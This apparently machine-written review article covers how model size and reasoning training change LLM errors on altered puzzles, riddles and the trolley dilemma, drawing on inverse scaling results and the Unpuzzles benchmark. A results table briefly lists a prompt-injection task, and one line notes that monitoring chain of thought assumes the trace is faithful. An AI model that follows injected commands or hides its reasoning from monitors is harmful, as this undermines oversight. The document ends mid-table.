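# How model size and reasoning training affect errors on altered dilemmas and puzzles

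## Altered problems, recited answers and how the errors are measured

An altered problem is a well-known puzzle, riddle or moral dilemma changed slightly so that the well-known answer no longer fits. Large language models often answer an altered problem as if it were the original. Researchers disagree about whether larger models and models trained to reason before answering make this error less often, partly because they measure it in different ways.

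In the usual version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) tests language models with an older wording by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, which makes the reader the driver and asks whether turning the trolley is morally permissible. Philosophers still argue about the case, but models tend to give a stock answer. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1 all judged pulling the lever permissible, because one death is better than five, and all gave that answer the top confidence rating.

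*Misguided Attention*, an online collection of altered problems by the developer cpldcpu (2024), changes one detail of the trolley problem so that the trolley hurtles "towards five dead people", while the person on the other track is alive. The correct answer is to leave the lever alone, because pulling it would kill the living person and save no one. A recited answer is the answer to the original problem, given to the altered one. Here, it would be roughly that you should pull the lever because losing one life is better than losing five (this is an illustration, not a recorded output).

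*Enhancing LLM Problem Solving with REAP* (2024), a paper on prompting methods, includes a real case of a recited answer to a related problem. In that version, the trolley rolls away from the five people, and the question is whether pulling the lever affects anyone's life. The recorded answer described pulling it as a choice "to sacrifice one person to save five". The problem puts nobody on the second track, so the person to be sacrificed came from the original dilemma.

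cpldcpu's explanation is that the original problems occur so often in training data that models take the altered version for the familiar one. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, found some support for this. They gave nine models the first 40% of each of 30 popular riddles and asked for the rest word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more often it solved that riddle, and the less often it solved a matched version with the trick removed. That is a correlation, but it is the one to expect if memory supplies the answer in both cases.

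### What size and reasoning training change

A language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its size usually means its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B has about 32 billion, and Qwen3-235B has about 235 billion. Developers often train larger models on more text as well. A larger model can store more famous problems with their stock answers, and it can also follow the wording of a question more closely. On an altered problem, the first ability can lower the score and the second can raise it, so the net effect of size is hard to predict. When performance falls as models get larger, the pattern is called inverse scaling; if performance recovers in the largest models, it is called U-shaped scaling. Researchers have looked for both patterns on the memo trap, a test in which the model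 must write a variation on a famous phrase and makes an error if it completes the original from memory.

Reasoning training comes after a model has learned from general text. It builds on chain of thought, the practice of having a model write out intermediate steps. The model learns, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced the first widely known example, o1, on September 12, 2024. The company reported that o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more test-time compute, which is the computation spent on answering one question. Researchers often measure test-time compute in reasoning tokens.

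The Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) released its model R1 on January 20, 2025, and published the method in some detail. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from an existing model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program can check. For each problem the model produced 16 attempts. An attempt earned a reward if its final answer was correct (and a further one for using the required format), and the algorithm then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

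advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, then, ignoring the format reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. This reward does not depend on the intermediate steps. During training, the experimental version R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. These are pass@1 scores, the share of single attempts that give the correct answer. The responses also grew much longer, with more checking and restarts.

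Some later models have a thinking mode, a setting that turns long reasoning on or off in the same model. On the trolley problem with five dead people, long reasoning could help or hurt. It gives the model more chances to take the word "dead" into account, but also more room to rebuild the familiar dilemma, step by step, despite that word.

### Three different errors

Plain recitation is the simplest failure. The answer belongs to the original, and nothing in the model's text registers the change.

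A model can also follow a familiar solution even though its reasoning trace states the condition that rules it out, which Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) call reasoning rigidity in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*. One of their puzzles concerns a pair of rabbits described as "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. A reasoning-trained model's trace rejected that reading as too trivial, treated the rabbits as temporarily infertile, and returned to the growing Fibonacci sequence that solves the original puzzle. In another case, the prompt stated that the puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, a classic exercise in moving disks between pegs, and the trace treated the statement as a typing error. In the trolley problem, the equivalent would be a trace that records the five people as dead, treats this as a mistake for "about to die", and recommends pulling the lever.

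Overcorrection is the opposite error, in which the model treats a genuine, unaltered problem as a trick question or an altered version. For example, a model given the ordinary trolley problem, with five living people on the track, might reply that the puzzle is a hoax because the five are beyond saving. Overcorrection is easy to confuse with looking for a clever answer to a riddle whose trick has been removed. Fascendini and colleagues use a riddle about a cowboy who rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday; the solution is that Friday is his horse. In their altered version he leaves on Monday, which simple counting explains. A model that still brings up the horse is reciting the original answer, even though its answer looks like overcorrection.

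### Why one score is not enough

Accuracy on altered problems is the obvious measure, but it doesn't separate these errors. Recitation and rigidity produce the same wrong answer, and so may an inability to solve the altered problem that is unrelated to the original. Overcorrection hardly shows up in the score and may even raise it, since a model that calls every familiar problem a trick will sometimes be right.

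Correct answers can mislead too. One example comes from Unpuzzles, the dataset of trivialized puzzles in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025). A trivialized puzzle has been altered to remove the difficulty, so a careful reading makes the answer obvious. In the original puzzle, 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons live on an island. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

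They can't all end up the same colour. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the third by two. Adding two changes a count's remainder after division by 3 in the same way as subtracting one, so all three remainders shift together and stay different if they start out different. Here they start as 1, 0 and 2. If the whole island were one colour, two of the counts would be zero and their remainders would be equal.

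The trivialized version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Now each purple one can meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings every chameleon is maroon. o1 correctly answered "yes", but it used the remainder argument from the original. It found that the argument no longer ruled out an all-maroon island and concluded that one was possible, without showing how the chameleons could get there. The answer counts as a success when accuracy is measured. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, use the term "fortuitous correctness" for a reasoning step of this type, in which a flawed premise happens to yield a correct conclusion. Such steps made up less than 6% of those they classified from five open models. The classifier was a language model that agreed with human annotators about 71% of the time, so the figure is rough.

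A sound test therefore needs at least three scores. The first is accuracy on the original problem, which shows whether the model can still solve it; a drop there would reveal overcorrection. The second is accuracy on the altered version. The third is accuracy on a context-shifted control, which keeps the altered problem's logic but changes the setting, to test whether the model can solve it when nothing recalls the original. For the chameleon puzzle, Malek and colleagues used 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever two fans of different teams meet, both switch to the third team. A control for the trolley problem could describe gas leaking into a locked morgue and a valve that would divert it into an office where a clerk is working.

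The table shows how the three scores separate models that look identical on altered problems. All its numbers are invented.

| Invented model | Original | Altered | Context-shifted control | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50% | 92% | Can do the reasoning; the familiar wording draws out the original's answer |
| B | 95% | 50% | 52% | Remembers the original, but can't reliably solve the altered problem in any wording |
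| C | 60% | 50% | 92% | Can do the reasoning, but suspects changes in familiar problems and often picks the wrong one |

A test needs the control to distinguish A from B, and the original problems to distinguish A from C. The originals also help identify a solver who takes everything literally. Fascendini and colleagues tested 100 people, who got 80.5% of the altered riddles right but only 50.5% of the genuine ones. Moral dilemmas are harder to score this way because the original trolley problem has no agreed answer. A test can still check whether the model describes the conflict correctly, with five living people at risk on one side and one on the other.

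Even three scores don't show whether model A's errors come from recitation or rigidity, so someone has to read the traces. Jang and colleagues had a language model judge whether the first 15 paragraphs of each trace reflected the stated conditions, then computed accuracy over only the attempts that passed, which they call p-pass@1. Suppose model A makes 100 attempts at altered problems and gets 50 right, and the traces for all 50 state the change. If 55 traces in total state it, p-pass@1 is 50 out of 55, or 91%, and nearly all the errors are recitations. If 95 do, p-pass@1 is 53% and most of the errors are cases of rigidity. The method requires access to the traces, but OpenAI chose to show users a summary of o1's chain of thought instead of the raw text. OpenAI also said its own hopes of monitoring that text depended on the assumption that it is "faithful and legible".

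### Comparing models fairly

When one released model does better on altered problems than another, the scores don't show why, because the two may differ in size, training data and several stages of training. The later model may also have been trained on the altered problems themselves, since cpldcpu's collection has been public since May 2024. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a base model, but the gap between them still reflects several differences in training. Besides a first round of reinforcement learning, R1 was trained on collected examples of conversational reasoning, on further data that included non-reasoning tasks, and in a second round of reinforcement learning that rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

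Switching a single model's thinking mode on and off gives a cleaner comparison, because the model's parameters and training stay the same. Jang and colleagues did this with Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also compared separate releases, such as ChatGPT-4o and o3-mini, but those comparisons deserve less weight. A model with its thinking mode off has still been through reasoning training, so switching modes measures the effect of the long trace but not how the training changed the model's shorter answers. Jang and colleagues also told every model to reason step by step in either mode, so they were comparing shorter reasoning with longer reasoning.

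## Model size and the memo trap

The memo trap is one of the simplest tests of recitation, with no puzzle to solve. One of its 936 prompts is 'Write a quote that ends in the word "heavy": Absence makes the heart grow'. The proverb ends in "fonder", so a model that completes it from memory breaks the instruction. Alisa Liu and Jiacheng Liu created the set and entered it in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reported the results. Crowd workers who checked a random sample of the items agreed with the intended answer every time.

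### How the test compares two endings

The model writes nothing of its own here. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of a longer ending is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For this item the scoring program looks up the model's probability for "heavy" and for "fonder", ignores every other ending, and works out the share that goes to the correct one:

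share of "heavy" = P(heavy) ÷ (P(heavy) + P(fonder))

The item counts as correct if that share is above one half, so random guessing would get 50%.

A model that has learned the proverb better can do worse on this measure even if it responds more strongly to the instruction. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Invented model | Prompt | P(heavy) | P(fonder) | Share of "heavy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
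| Small | Proverb only | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 33% |
| Small | Instruction and proverb | 0.002 | 0.001 | 67% |
| Large | Proverb only | 0.0005 | 0.9 | 0.06% |
| Large | Instruction and proverb | 0.15 | 0.6 | 20% |

Adding the instruction raises the small model's odds of "heavy" against "fonder" from 1:2 to 2:1, a factor of 4, and the large model's from 1:1,800 to 1:4, a factor of 450. On the memo trap, the small model is still scored right and the large one wrong, even though, if both wrote freely, the large model would produce "heavy" 15% of the time and the small one 0.2% of the time.

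Larger models may score lower on this test only because their memory of the phrase has grown faster than their response to the instruction, so a lower score doesn't show that they are worse at following instructions. Also running each item without the instruction would separate the two effects, but the contest scored models only on the full prompt.

Scores near 50% also need care, because a model that knows neither the proverb nor what the instruction means will get about half right by chance. If a small model scores 52% and a larger one 30%, the larger one has acquired a preference for the wrong answer, but it hasn't necessarily lost a skill that the small one had.

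### What the Prize found

The contest ran over two rounds and drew 99 submissions. Entrants had to supply at least 300 examples and show that performance fell as OpenAI's GPT-3 models got larger. The organizers then ran the entries on unreleased models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting a quirk of GPT-3. Eleven tasks won third prizes. The organizers gave no second or grand prizes, mainly because the entries hadn't made a strong enough case that the failures would matter in real use.

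The models date from before the middle of 2023, and most had only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict general text. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists the sizes of the main families. GPT-3 ran from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, Anthropic's models from 13 million to 52 billion, and DeepMind's Gopher from 44 million to 280 billion. The largest model in DeepMind's Chinchilla family had 70 billion parameters, but it was trained on about four times as much text as the largest Gopher, so the two took almost the same amount of computation to train. McKenzie and colleagues ordered models by that computation, so a model they call larger may have more parameters or may have been trained on more data.

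On the memo trap, accuracy fell steadily with size in most model families. It rose a little at the largest sizes of OPT, Meta's openly released family, and in Google's PaLM at its very largest size, but both families still began above chance and ended below it. Because families with different training data produced similar curves, McKenzie and colleagues concluded that the effect didn't depend on a particular collection of text.

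GPT-4, which was then new, scored below chance and lower than every GPT-3 model. A version with extra training on human preferences also scored below chance. This is the most striking result in the set, because the same two models did well on three other prize-winning tasks, including one on logical inference where most model families' accuracy had collapsed. But OpenAI sent the scores privately, with no further details about either model. The organizers had no figure for the computation behind the scores, so they could only mark GPT-4's accuracy at the edge of the graph.

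Anthropic's models improved at every size when the prompt included other memo trap items with their answers, but the larger models still did worse than the smaller ones.

McKenzie and colleagues point out a flaw in the test. A model may give "fonder" a high probability because the sentence could continue past that word and still obey the instruction, as in "Absence makes the heart grow fonder and the suitcase heavy" (an invented example). They suggest adding a full stop to each option to rule this out. The item they print already has the full stops, so the flaw doesn't affect it, and they don't estimate how many of the 936 items it does affect.

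A sister task called Resisting Correction gave less regular results. The model must repeat a sentence exactly, including an error such as "prios" for "priors". Small models usually copied the error, and larger ones corrected it more often. Several model families improved again at their largest sizes, but Chinchilla was the only family whose largest model did better than its smallest. The decline was steeper in models trained further to follow instructions or suit human preferences, which is odd because copying a sentence is a simple instruction. Such training evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will follow an instruction that conflicts with a strong expectation about the text.

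### Whether the memo trap turned upward

Wei and colleagues at Google ran the same prompts on PaLM, whose largest model had 540 billion parameters and took about five times as much computation to train as any model in the original Prize contest. Six of the eleven tasks showed U-shaped scaling, meaning that accuracy fell and then rose as models got larger. One task improved throughout, and four still got worse with size. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each task. The last column shows the 540B model's results when the prompt included one solved example with its reasoning written out.

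| Task | What the model must do | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Wei and colleagues' label | 540B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo trap | End a famous phrase differently | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped | 82.5 |
| Resisting Correction | Copy a sentence with its error | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped | 98.1 |
| Redefine | Use a symbol's new meaning | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Inverse | 71.4 |
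| Negation QA | Answer a question containing "not" | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped | 89.0 |
| Modus Tollens | Accept a valid inference | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped | 99.99 |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, whatever the outcome | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped | 97.1 |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped | 32.5 |
| Into the Unknown | Pick the fact that adds information | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Inverse | 83.4 |
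| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Inverse | 52.2 |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after misleading examples | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Positive | 64.5 |
| Prompt Injection (loss; lower is better) | Ignore an inserted command | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | Inverse | not tested |

Accuracy on the memo trap rose from 31.0% at 62B to 40.2% at 540B, but the largest model was still below chance and 14 points behind the smallest. A task is labeled "U-shaped" if accuracy falls and then rises with model size, however high it ends. The 540B model beat the 1B model on only two of the six tasks with that label, Hindsight Neglect and Sig Figs.

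The drop at the left end of the curve is also weaker evidence of a size effect than it looks, because the 1B model was trained on 40 billion tokens and the other three on 780 billion. As accuracy fell from 54.6% to 33.5%, parameters increased eightfold and training text almost twentyfold. Among the three models with equal training data, accuracy went from 33.5% to 31.0% and then to 40.2%. With 936 items, the 2.5-point dip could easily be noise, and the 9-point rise probably isn't. The PaLM results alone are little evidence that extra parameters made the memo trap harder, and some evidence that they eventually helped.

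Prompting changed the scores much more than size did. Wei and colleagues gave the models a fixed solved example, with and without its reasoning. Without the reasoning, the 62B model scored 69.7% on the memo trap and the 540B model 65.9%. Adding the reasoning raised these scores to 90.4% and 82.5%, but the 540B model still scored lower. The 1B model's score fell from 55.1% to 4.5% when the reasoning was added, which Wei and colleagues attributed to very small models' limited ability to produce a chain of thought.

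These gains need two qualifications. In the runs with reasoning, the models wrote their answers freely and a program looked for an exact match. This replaced the comparison of two probabilities, in which guessing would score 50%. A solved example also shows the model what sort of trap to expect, and people who send altered puzzles to a chatbot don't normally include such an example. On some tasks, adding written reasoning to the solved example made results worse, lowering the 540B model's score from 72.8% to 32.5% on Sig Figs and from 79.3% to 64.5% on Repetitive Algebra.

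Wei and colleagues suggest that the curve falls and then rises because each task contains an easier distractor task. For the memo trap, the distractor is repeating the quote. In their explanation, small models do both tasks badly, medium ones manage the distractor, and large ones learn to ignore it and follow the prompt. They call this speculative and didn't test it. If it is right, a sufficiently large model should get the memo trap right.

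McKenzie and colleagues find this explanation plausible for some of the tasks but put the memo trap in a different group, along with Resisting Correction and Redefine. They argue that in these tasks the prompt conflicts with what the model learned in pretraining, and that larger models rely more on what they learned. They thought the outcome at greater scale was hard to predict. Models might learn when to give the prompt priority, or the pretraining text might dominate more and more, because pretraining trains models to predict such text. GPT-4's score fits the second, more pessimistic possibility, and PaLM's upturn fits the first. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, so the two results can't be plotted on a single curve of score against size.

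### Memory growing during training

The PaLM models were trained on uneven amounts of data, which made it hard to separate the effect of model size from the effect of training data. *Emergent Inabilities?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023) used a better suited family, Pythia, whose eight openly released models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Pythia's developers also saved copies of each model at regular points during training. Michaelov and Bergen tested each model at eight of these points, from 4 billion tokens to the end, on ten of the Prize tasks and two versions of a test of common misconceptions.

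Larger models were less accurate on the memo trap. Accuracy also fell as training went on, and fell faster in the larger models. All three effects appeared in a regression over the 64 results (8 models at 8 points in training), with t-values of −10.1 for size, −11.3 for training tokens and −9.7 for their interaction. A t-value is an estimate divided by its standard error, and anything beyond about 2 in either direction is conventionally significant. These values overstate the certainty, since eight snapshots of one model aren't eight independent observations. The pattern is still hard to dismiss, and differences in data can't explain the size effect, because every Pythia model was trained on the same text.

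McKenzie and colleagues had followed Anthropic's models through training in the same way, up to 400 billion tokens. The small models got better at the memo trap with more training, while the large models first improved and then got worse. This may be because a model learns the general sense of the instruction early, but its memory of famous phrases keeps getting stronger long afterwards.

Pythia's results on Resisting Correction were different. Performance improved with model size and training, until the 12B model, which had been among the best at the task, started to get worse late in its training. In Anthropic's family, only the 52B model declined. Michaelov and Bergen suggest that performance on the two tasks may follow the same course, with the decline starting later on Resisting Correction. Their largest model was too small to check this.

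Memorization research supports the same conclusion. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Nicholas Carlini and others, in which models ten times larger memorized roughly 19% more of their training data. Models are much more likely to memorize text that occurs many times in the data, as proverbs do. For any given number of repetitions, the larger of two otherwise identical models was more likely to reproduce the passage.

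There is reason to expect a limit, though, because pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies in real text, where "fonder" almost always, but not always, follows the opening of this proverb. Once a model has matched that frequency, more memorization won't make "fonder" any more likely, but the model can still get better at following the instruction. If so, performance should recover first on the most famous phrases and later on less famous ones. This is conjecture, but splitting the 936 items by how common each phrase is would test it.

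In much newer models, Fascendini and colleagues linked memorized riddles to errors on the altered versions, but the models' scores don't line up with size in any obvious way. The gap between scores on genuine and altered riddles was largest in Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and smallest in Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three are top or near-top models from large companies that don't publish parameter counts. A wide gap can also come from an excellent score on the genuine riddles.

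### Evidence from newer models

Published memo trap scores for recent models are scarce. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) includes some for Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, but the experiment varied reasoning length, not model size. New scores would also be harder to interpret, because the Prize's organizers put the winning datasets online and later models may have been trained on them.

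Tasks similar to Redefine have had more attention. An original Redefine prompt might redefine π as 462 and ask for its first digit. In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) gave well-known physical constants and units of measure new values and asked questions that depended on them. Larger models performed worse and were more confident in their wrong answers. Changing the prompt or answer format affected the results, but models still fell back on memorized values.

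*Code over Words* (2026) found an effect in the same direction in two of Meta's Llama 3 models, and then reversed it. The test changed the rules of a game in ways that conflicted with the usual meanings of the words. When the rules were in ordinary English, the 70B model followed the usual meanings more than the 8B model did. When the rules were variable assignments in program code, the larger model did better. On the study's index, the 70B model rose from −0.18 in English to +0.29 in code. It could evidently work with the new rules, but the familiar words interfered, much as model A in the previous section's invented table solves the context-shifted control but fails the altered problem.

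However, code helps only if the names in it don't already have a familiar use. McKenzie and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone and others swapped two of Python's built-in functions and asked models to continue the program. Larger models did worse. The names of built-in functions, like proverbs, are familiar to a model trained on a lot of Python.

All of these tasks were designed so that memory works against the correct answer, so they can't show how common the problem is. Broader surveys suggest that smaller models rarely beat larger ones. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compared the smallest and largest model in several families of vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The smaller model was clearly ahead in 9 of 666 comparisons. Performance often rose and fell several times from one size to the next, so a comparison of only two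 models is weak evidence of inverse scaling.

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) compared small and large models question by question, using 31 models, from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks in mathematics, science, reading and common sense. The small models did better on average than the large ones on 115 problems (7.7%), by a mean of 28.4 percentage points. The large models did better on 715.

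The 28.4-point gap is partly a result of how Hakim selected the problems. Hakim chose the 115 problems because small models had beaten large ones on them, then measured by how much. Even if size made no difference, small models would beat large ones on some problems by luck, and a sample of only those problems could show a large gap. Using half of the models to select the problems and the other half to measure the gap would remove this bias.

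His explanation is that large models make errors because their answers are too long. He tested this by giving the 115 problems to seven models and limiting their answers to under 50 words for mathematics and 10 words for reading comprehension. The four large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the three small models' fell from 84.4% to 81.3%, which shrank the gap from 44.2 points to 14.8. The large models overtook the small ones by 7.7 points on the mathematics questions and 15.9 points on the advanced science questions. On BoolQ, a reading comprehension test, shortening the answers didn't help, and the gap widened slightly from 23.5 to 24.3 points.

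Some of that change is probably real, but the same selection problem affects it. Each model gave one fixed answer per problem, and the problems were chosen because the large models had mostly answered them wrong. Almost any change to the prompt would produce new answers, and those would tend to be better than the failures used to select the problems. A control with a different but equally long prompt would show how much of the 26 points comes from brevity. Hakim calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound because he picked the large models partly for their tendency to overthink. Two of the four, at 32 billion and 67 billion parameters, also fall short of his 70-billion threshold for "large".

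Hakim argues that memorization doesn't cause the errors, mainly because the models' answers varied in wording and length and most of the large models' errors were long and badly reasoned. This evidence has little bearing on whether models recite familiar answers to altered puzzles, because the benchmark questions aren't altered versions of famous ones and a model can recite the solution to the wrong puzzle at length and in new wording.

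Larger models mostly do better on one related task. *Wait, that's not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions in which every option was wrong, such as 0 + 0 with the options 1 and 4. A model succeeded if it objected or gave the correct answer anyway. Some prompts warned that the answer might be missing, others gave no guidance, and the hardest told the model to choose an option regardless. These are the results for Llama 3.1 on the arithmetic questions, with an ordinary version for comparison.

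| Llama 3.1 | With a warning | No guidance | Told to choose | Ordinary version, one option correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 83.6% |
| 70B | 86.4% | 60.0% | 50.0% | 96.4% |
| 405B | 100% | 42.5% | 91.5% | 94.5% |

The 8B model could do the sums but never objected. The 70B model did far better. Without guidance, the 405B model did worse than the 70B model, so the improvement with size is less steady than the paper's summary suggests. Much of that drop may come from how the instruction to reply only with A or B was phrased. On one set, the 405B model scored 42.5% with the original phrasing but averaged 80.2% across six different phrasings.

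Unlike the memo trap, this task has no famous text that could lead a model to the wrong answer, since "0 + 0 is 4" isn't a well-known saying. A larger model has to notice that the question is faulty and act on it, and its better memory for popular text doesn't make that harder. An altered puzzle requires the same of a model, but it also has a well-known answer that the model may repeat by mistake.

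Training after pretraining can matter more than size. Without guidance, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen2-Math-7B objected to or corrected the question 99% of the time, but the version tuned on human preferences did so only 16% of the time. DeepSeekMath-7B's rate rose from 12% after instruction training to 100% after preference training. Góral and colleagues also found that, without guidance, GPT-4o never objected, while o1-mini, a small reasoning-trained model, did so 41.8% of the time.

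## Reasoning-trained models on puzzles made trivial

A few months before OpenAI released o1-preview, the first version of o1, Williams and Huckle (2024) collected 30 questions in *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong* that people answer easily but well-known models often missed. Twelve were logic puzzles. *Enhancing LLM Problem Solving with REAP* later used these questions to compare o1-preview with ordinary models. With a plain prompt, o1-preview already did well. A longer prompt that told the model to take every statement literally raised GPT-4o's score by 66% but improved o1-preview's only modestly. These results were an early sign that reasoning training helps, though 30 questions are too few for a close comparison.

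Malek and colleagues built the larger Unpuzzles set, which pairs every trivialized puzzle with its original.

### Accuracy on 97 trivialized puzzles

The set contains 97 well-known puzzles from the web. People made each one trivial by hand, changing as few words as possible. In one of the original puzzles, 100 people walk past a row of 100 closed lockers. The first person opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third changes the state of every third one, and so on. A locker changes state once for each divisor of its number, and only square numbers have an odd number of divisors, so the ten lockers with square numbers end up open. In the trivial version, only the first two people walk past. The second closes half of the lockers, which leaves 50 open, but Gemini still answered 10.

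The editors also had to check that large models still gave the original solution, and to start again if the models didn't. The set therefore leaves out alterations that those models handled well, so a model's score on it isn't an estimate of how well it does on altered puzzles in general. The filter may also distort comparisons between models, because it is biased against the ones used for the check. Malek and colleagues don't list those models, but they can't include any released afterwards.

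Four people graded the final answers, ignoring the reasoning. One person marked each answer, and the four settled ambiguous cases together. These are the percentages of correct answers, ordered by score on the trivialized puzzles.

| Model | Type | Original | Trivialized | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Ordinary | 79.4 | 17.5 | 61.9 |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 75.3 | 19.6 | 55.7 |
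| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ordinary | 63.9 | 27.8 | 36.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Ordinary | 68.0 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Ordinary | 78.4 | 38.1 | 40.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Thinking mode off | 77.3 | 48.5 | 28.8 |
| o1 | Reasoning-trained | 86.7 | 59.8 | 26.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning-trained | 87.6 | 59.8 | 27.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning-trained | 93.8 | 62.9 | 30.9 |
| o3 | Reasoning-trained | 87.6 | 74.2 | 13.4 |

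Each drop in the last column is the difference between the two published scores. The drops range from 13.4 points for o3 to 61.9 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. In their text, Malek and colleagues give drops of 9.1 and 54 points for the same two models, figures that don't match their table.

All four reasoning-trained models beat every other model on the trivialized puzzles. The 40-point difference between GPT-4o and o1 is far too large to be due to chance, since its standard error with 97 puzzles is about 6 points. The 11-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 is much less certain, with a standard error of about 7 points.

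Even o3 did worse on the easy versions than on the hard ones. A person who could solve the original locker puzzle would be very unlikely to fail the two-person version, so ability alone doesn't explain the scores.

### How much of the original stays in the answer

o1's answer to the trivialized chameleon puzzle (15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon) counted as correct, although its argument came from the original. It defined a quantity S, the number of purple chameleons plus twice the number of yellow ones, and kept only its remainder after division by 3. No meeting changes that remainder. When a purple and a yellow chameleon meet, for example, the sum falls by 1 + 2 = 3. At the start the sum is 15 + 30 = 45, so the remainder is 0. It would be 2 if all 47 chameleons were purple, 1 if they were all yellow and 0 if they were all maroon. o1 concluded that they could all turn maroon.

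This calculation rules out an all-purple or all-yellow island, but it doesn't prove that an all-maroon one is possible. An island with three purple chameleons and no others has the same remainder, 0, as an all-maroon island, but its chameleons can never change colour because they have no chameleon of another colour to meet. Gemini 1.5 Pro also started from the remainders in the original solution, and its final answer was wrong.

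Malek and colleagues had graders check every answer for this kind of leftover, meaning any assumption or reasoning step wrongly carried over from the original puzzle. The graders also counted the wrong answers that reproduced almost the entire original solution. The researchers left out R1 and o3, which often gave only a final answer. The table shows the number of answers out of 97. Its last column gives the number of correct answers without leftovers, calculated by subtraction.

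| Model | Wrong, near-copy of the original solution | Wrong, with other leftovers | Correct, with leftovers | Correct, no leftovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40 | 33 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 31 | 32 | 13 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 25 | 12 | 15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36 | 16 | 6 | 31 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 14 | 23 | 4 | 43 |
| o1 | 22 | 10 | 6 | 52 |
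| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 | 10 | 4 | 57 |

GPT-4o got 19 trivialized puzzles right, but 13 of those answers still contained parts of the original solution. Only 6 of its correct answers had none, compared with 52 for o1. On this stricter count, o1's lead over GPT-4o is wider than on accuracy alone.

The remaining errors are similar in both models. Leftovers appear in 32 of o1's 39 wrong answers and 63 of GPT-4o's 78, about four in five for each. o1 copied whole solutions more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking mode off (22 times against 14), although Claude made more errors overall. This difference shouldn't be attributed to reasoning training, since Gemini 2.0 Flash, which isn't a reasoning model, produced 36 near-copies.

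In one of its near-copies, o1 answered a version of the Linda problem, a test of probability judgment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. The original describes a politically active woman and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The first must be at least as likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The trivialized version states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in the movement, so the description gives the answer. o1 recognized the original problem, set out the options of what it called the "classic form", explained why two conditions together can't be more likely than one of them alone, and chose the bank teller.

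### The same logic in new wording

A near-copy is good evidence of recitation, and context-shifted controls are a second test for it. Malek and colleagues made these controls for 64 of the trivialized puzzles, choosing puzzles whose answers were numbers or categories so that a program could check them. The scores are percentages.

| Model | Original | Trivialized | Context-shifted control |
|---|---|---|---|
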